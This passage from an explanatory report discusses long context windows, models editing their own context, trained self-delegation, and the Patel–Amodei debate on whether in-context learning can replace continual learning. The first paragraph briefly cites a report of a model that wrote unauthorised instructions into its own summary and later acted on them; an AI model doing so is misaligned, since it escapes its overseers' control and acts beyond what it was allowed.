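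Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) went further in *Context Language Models*, giving the model its whole context as a file that it could edit freely. Models kept scoreboards, deleted failed searches and wrote small programs to shorten old results. On ten EdgeBench tasks with a limit of 32,000 tokens, Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 51.0 with free editing, compared with 42.3 with ordinary summaries. That 8.7-point gain is larger than Opus 4.8's gain from a window five times as long, though the tasks and limits differed. Free editing also has a risk. Shao and colleagues cite an OpenAI report of a model that put unauthorised instructions into its own summary and later acted on them.

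Models can also learn this skill through training. Sandlund's small Qwen model, described earlier, learned to split counting tasks among copies of itself. When order matters, each copy reads one piece of the text and passes its running notes to the next. The model has only two tools, one that reads a stretch of the text and one that starts a fresh copy with written instructions.

Untrained models used these tools badly. Claude Opus 4.6 started so many copies that a 100-question test cost more than \$300, and it still overcounted. The trained model coped with texts of 320,000 tokens, although no text in its training was longer than 14,000. However, its score on a task that asks for the most common words in a text fell from 1.00 at 10,000 tokens to 0.18 at 320,000, because the copies didn't pass on enough of their counts to produce correct totals.

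### Can in-context learning replace continual learning?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that longer context windows can't let AI agents learn on the job. Patel compares the approach to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners, where each student makes one attempt and leaves, and the next gets written notes on what went wrong. However good the notes become, no student will play well on the first try. Patel agrees that models learn within a session, and finds that a model's suggestions improve after Patel rewrites a bad paragraph. But the model loses that understanding when the session ends, and Patel expects summaries to preserve it poorly outside software. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn a white-collar job as well as a person does. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*,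 OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed that the inability to learn on the job was a major bottleneck.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that other problems, such as being bad agents or getting confused, hold models back on most useful tasks. Greenblatt thought that fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcast work, and that better continual learning might well develop from in-context learning.

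Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more optimistic in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei compared in-context learning to human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". He thought a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. A model can read a company's code into its window and start work, whereas a new programmer might need six months to understand the code. He thought that broad training plus in-context learning might be enough for AI to do most valuable work, and that lengthening the window was an engineering problem that involved training on longer texts and storing the cache. Asked when an AI would match a video editor with six months' experience, he guessed one to three years, with about even odds.

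Patel objected that code is unusual because it already contains most of what a programmer needs to know, and that context windows had barely grown since GPT-4 Turbo. The first objection is stronger. Google already offered million-token windows, which weakens the second, but growth since then has been as slow as Patel suggested.

The saxophone comparison is a stronger argument against notes than against long windows. The students have only a description of earlier attempts, whereas a model with a large enough window would have every attempt and its result. Whether that would be enough depends on what the job requires. In the experiments described earlier, prompted models were good at using facts stated in the text, often better than fine-tuned ones, but worse at working out a rule from many examples. An editor can write down an instruction such as "never cut the guest's jokes", but learning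 which clips will do well is more like working out a rule from many examples.

A fair test would give one agent the full record of six months of edits and corrections, and another a few pages of notes. If the full record made no difference, that would count against Amodei's view. Patel's view would be weakened if an agent with fixed weights did as well as an editor with six months' experience. The experiments so far have been much shorter, with even EdgeBench's longest runs lasting only 72 hours.

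Updating the weights would also change how developers and regulators check that a model is safe. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel points out that many proposed rules assume that a developer trains a model, tests it and then releases it. A model that changes every day would no longer be the one the developer tested. An agent that learns only through its context keeps the tested weights, although what it reads can still change how it behaves.

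Patel's timeline has since become much shorter, though not because of longer context windows. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because AI will soon do AI research itself. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintains that models are less productive at work because they lack some learning abilities. A co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario had responded to the original essay along the same lines, giving even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028. On this view, automated researchers would find a way for models to keep learning, whether or not context windows grow.
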